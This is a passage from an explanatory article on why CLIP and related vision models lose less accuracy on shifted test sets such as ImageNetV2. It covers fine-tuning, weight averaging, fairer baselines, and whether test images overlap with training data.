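The two models had similar effective robustness, although the second never used a language model. The team also tested three methods that train on ImageNet pictures with losses similar to CLIP's, and found little or no effective robustness. They concluded that the training distribution is the main cause of the gain. Captions help indirectly by letting researchers use a varied collection of pictures without paying anyone to label it.

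Results from later models are consistent with this. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that CLIP models trained on any of several web datasets are robust to shifts from ImageNet, but those trained on ImageNet-Captions are not.

The comparison on YFCC-15M involved models with less than 40% accuracy on ImageNet, so it is weaker evidence about a model with 76%. It also does not show which property of the pictures matters. A web collection has more styles, viewpoints and subjects than ImageNet, and may contain more pictures that resemble the test images. Radford and colleagues found that a network trained on Flickr pictures from YFCC did about as well on average as one trained on an equally large sample of CLIP's data, so their own collection was not essential.

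### What fine-tuning takes away

Most earlier models trained on extra data had been fine-tuned on ImageNet before testing. Andreassen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning hid the models' robustness, so they tested networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Networks pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images, rose well above the ImageNetV2 line and then fell back to it. Networks that started from random weights stayed near the line throughout training.

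Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still rising while effective robustness fell. The network improved more on the old images than on the new ones, until its accuracy matched the line's prediction. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, the same network kept some of its effective robustness to the end.

The team also tested a JFT network without fine-tuning by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same. JFT has labels instead of captions, so this different experiment also supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion.

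Effective robustness peaked higher with larger networks and with larger, more varied pretraining sets. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 pictures gave more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 than fine-tuning on 5,000 randomly chosen ones, but lower final accuracy.

Mania and Sra's explanation of the line assumes that a weaker model rarely gets an image right that a stronger one gets wrong. Andreassen and colleagues found that this fails for the JFT network at its peak and for zero-shot CLIP. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every standard model. The JFT network got 10% of these right and CLIP about 8%. These two models therefore seem to get different images wrong than standard models do. The 237 images that the JFT network got right came from 198 classes, and the team saw no pattern in them.

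To test whether fine-tuning hurts robustness by making a network forget what it learned earlier, the team fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures mixed into the training data. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without these pictures but only to 63% with them. Adding them did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1.

### Averaging two sets of weights

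Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to recover part of the loss. They kept the weights $\theta_0$ of the zero-shot model, fine-tuned a copy to get weights $\theta_1$, and averaged the two:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight in the new network is halfway between its old and fine-tuned values. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and apparently stays close enough to it that accuracy remains high all the way between the two sets of weights.

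The next table shows the effect on ImageNetV2. The last column uses the line from Andreassen and colleagues, so the values for the two 2019 networks are close to zero. The first CLIP row and the row for the trained last layer come from Radford and colleagues, and the other CLIP rows come from Wortsman and colleagues.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Loss (points) | Distance from the line (points) |
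|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (2019 study) | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | +0.3 |
| PNASNet (2019 study) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | −0.2 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 6.1 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, last layer trained | 85.4 | 75.9 | 9.5 | +0.1 |
| CLIP, all layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.4 | −0.1 |
| CLIP, averaged weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 7.3 | +1.8 |

The averaged network has the highest accuracy on both test sets. Its distance from the line is less than a third of zero-shot CLIP's, so the recovery is only partial by that measure. It is still the better choice for classifying new photographs, with 79.5% accuracy against zero-shot CLIP's 70.1%.

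Averaging recovers a larger share of the lost accuracy on larger shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 89.0% to 79.8%, and averaging raised it to 89.4%. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, where there was less accuracy to recover, the averaged networks scored about 2 points higher than the fine-tuned ones.

Wortsman and colleagues also looked at images that the zero-shot model and a version with a trained last layer classified differently. On most shifted sets, the averaged model's predictions matched the zero-shot model's more often. On ImageNetV2, as on ImageNet itself, they matched the trained version's more often. For CLIP, ImageNetV2 seems to be much more like the original test set than sketches or ObjectNet are.

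Fine-tuning also makes accuracy on the original test set a less reliable guide to accuracy on shifted images. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies on shifted images that differed by up to 8 points. Results also conflict on which layers to train. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, training only the last layer preserved more accuracy on shifted images than training all layers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite for transfers between domains such as infographics and quick drawings, where training only the last layer gave 61% and full fine-tuning gave 73%.

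### Is the ImageNet line a fair baseline?

Effective robustness adjusts for a model's ImageNet accuracy. When all the models in a comparison trained on ImageNet, this accuracy measures how well each has learned its training distribution, but it does not measure this for a model trained on web pictures.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They proposed predicting accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on several test sets that together cover the training distributions of all the models compared. If the models were trained on ImageNet or one web collection, for instance, the baseline uses accuracy on two test sets instead of one. CLIP-like models showed much smaller gains under this measure.

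This weakens the claim that CLIP has a special ability to cope with unfamiliar pictures, though CLIP still gets more ObjectNet pictures right than FixRes does. The result also fits Fang and colleagues' finding, because if varied training pictures cause the gain, adjusting for how well a model does on such pictures should remove much of it. Which baseline to use depends on whether the question is if web data helps, or if a model does better than its accuracy on web pictures would predict.

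### Do web collections contain the test images?

CLIP might also do well because its training data included the test images or close copies of them. Radford and colleagues searched for such copies in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2% and an average of 3.2%. Accuracy on the full test sets rarely differed by more than 0.1 points from accuracy on the images without a detected copy. The largest overlap, 21.5%, raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the text paired with a training image is often unrelated to what the test measures.

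The detector may have missed some copies among 400 million pictures. But about one ImageNetV2 image in six would have to be a copy to explain the whole result on that test set, assuming CLIP got every copied image right and was on the line for all the others. Copies cannot explain the result on ObjectNet, because CLIP's training set is older than ObjectNet's pictures.

A model might still benefit from training pictures that are merely similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed the pictures most similar to the shifted test sets from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, so that the rest were no closer to those sets than ImageNet's training pictures are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures lost accuracy on some sets but stayed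 accurate overall, so the closest matches were not the main cause of CLIP's accuracy on the shifted sets.

Their method removed individual pictures, not whole styles, so a training set with no near match to a particular sketch of a dog can still contain thousands of other sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore divided LAION pictures by style and trained CLIP only on natural photographs. These models did much worse on renditions, and the team concluded that a large part of CLIP's performance on such test sets comes from training on examples of the same style.

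CLIP's larger gains on sketches and paintings therefore mostly show that it has learned from sketches and paintings. This explanation works less well for ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet. CLIP's gain there was also smaller.

### Recent encoders and the meaning of "in-distribution"

Researchers still use ImageNetV2 to test new models. *IronViT* (2026) compares recent vision encoders, networks that turn pictures into numbers for other systems to use, on zero-shot classification. Its test sets are ImageNet, ImageNetV2, sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A. PE-Core and SigLIP2, which were trained directly on pictures paired with text, had the highest average accuracy.

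An average over such different sets cannot show whether the loss on ImageNetV2 has shrunk. The gap between a model's ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores must also be interpreted carefully, because the line predicts a smaller loss for better models: 11.2 points at an ImageNet accuracy of 80%, 9.8 at 85% and 7.7 at 90%. A new encoder with 85% on ImageNet would have to score well above 75.2% on ImageNetV2 to show more improvement than the line predicts.

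Multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, can also lose accuracy because of how the classes are named. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and three others on ImageNet, using class names that researchers had rewritten by hand. All five did better on images with only one valid label. If ImageNetV2 has a larger share of images with several valid labels than ImageNet, as some of the relabelling studies suggest, these models could score lower on it even if they recognise everything in the pictures.

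It is hard to say what "in-distribution" means for CLIP. ImageNet's validation images and ImageNetV2 both came mainly or entirely from Flickr, and CLIP's training data include millions of Flickr pictures, so ImageNetV2 may be as close to CLIP's training data as the original validation set is. Wortsman and colleagues therefore use the term "reference distribution" instead. Miller and colleagues reserve "in-distribution" for the task's labelled training set and warn that pretraining changes the term's meaning.

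Web training data can still lack some kinds of images. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing like MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's training data. Zero-shot CLIP classified 88% of those digits correctly, while a linear classifier trained on raw MNIST pixels reached 92.5%.
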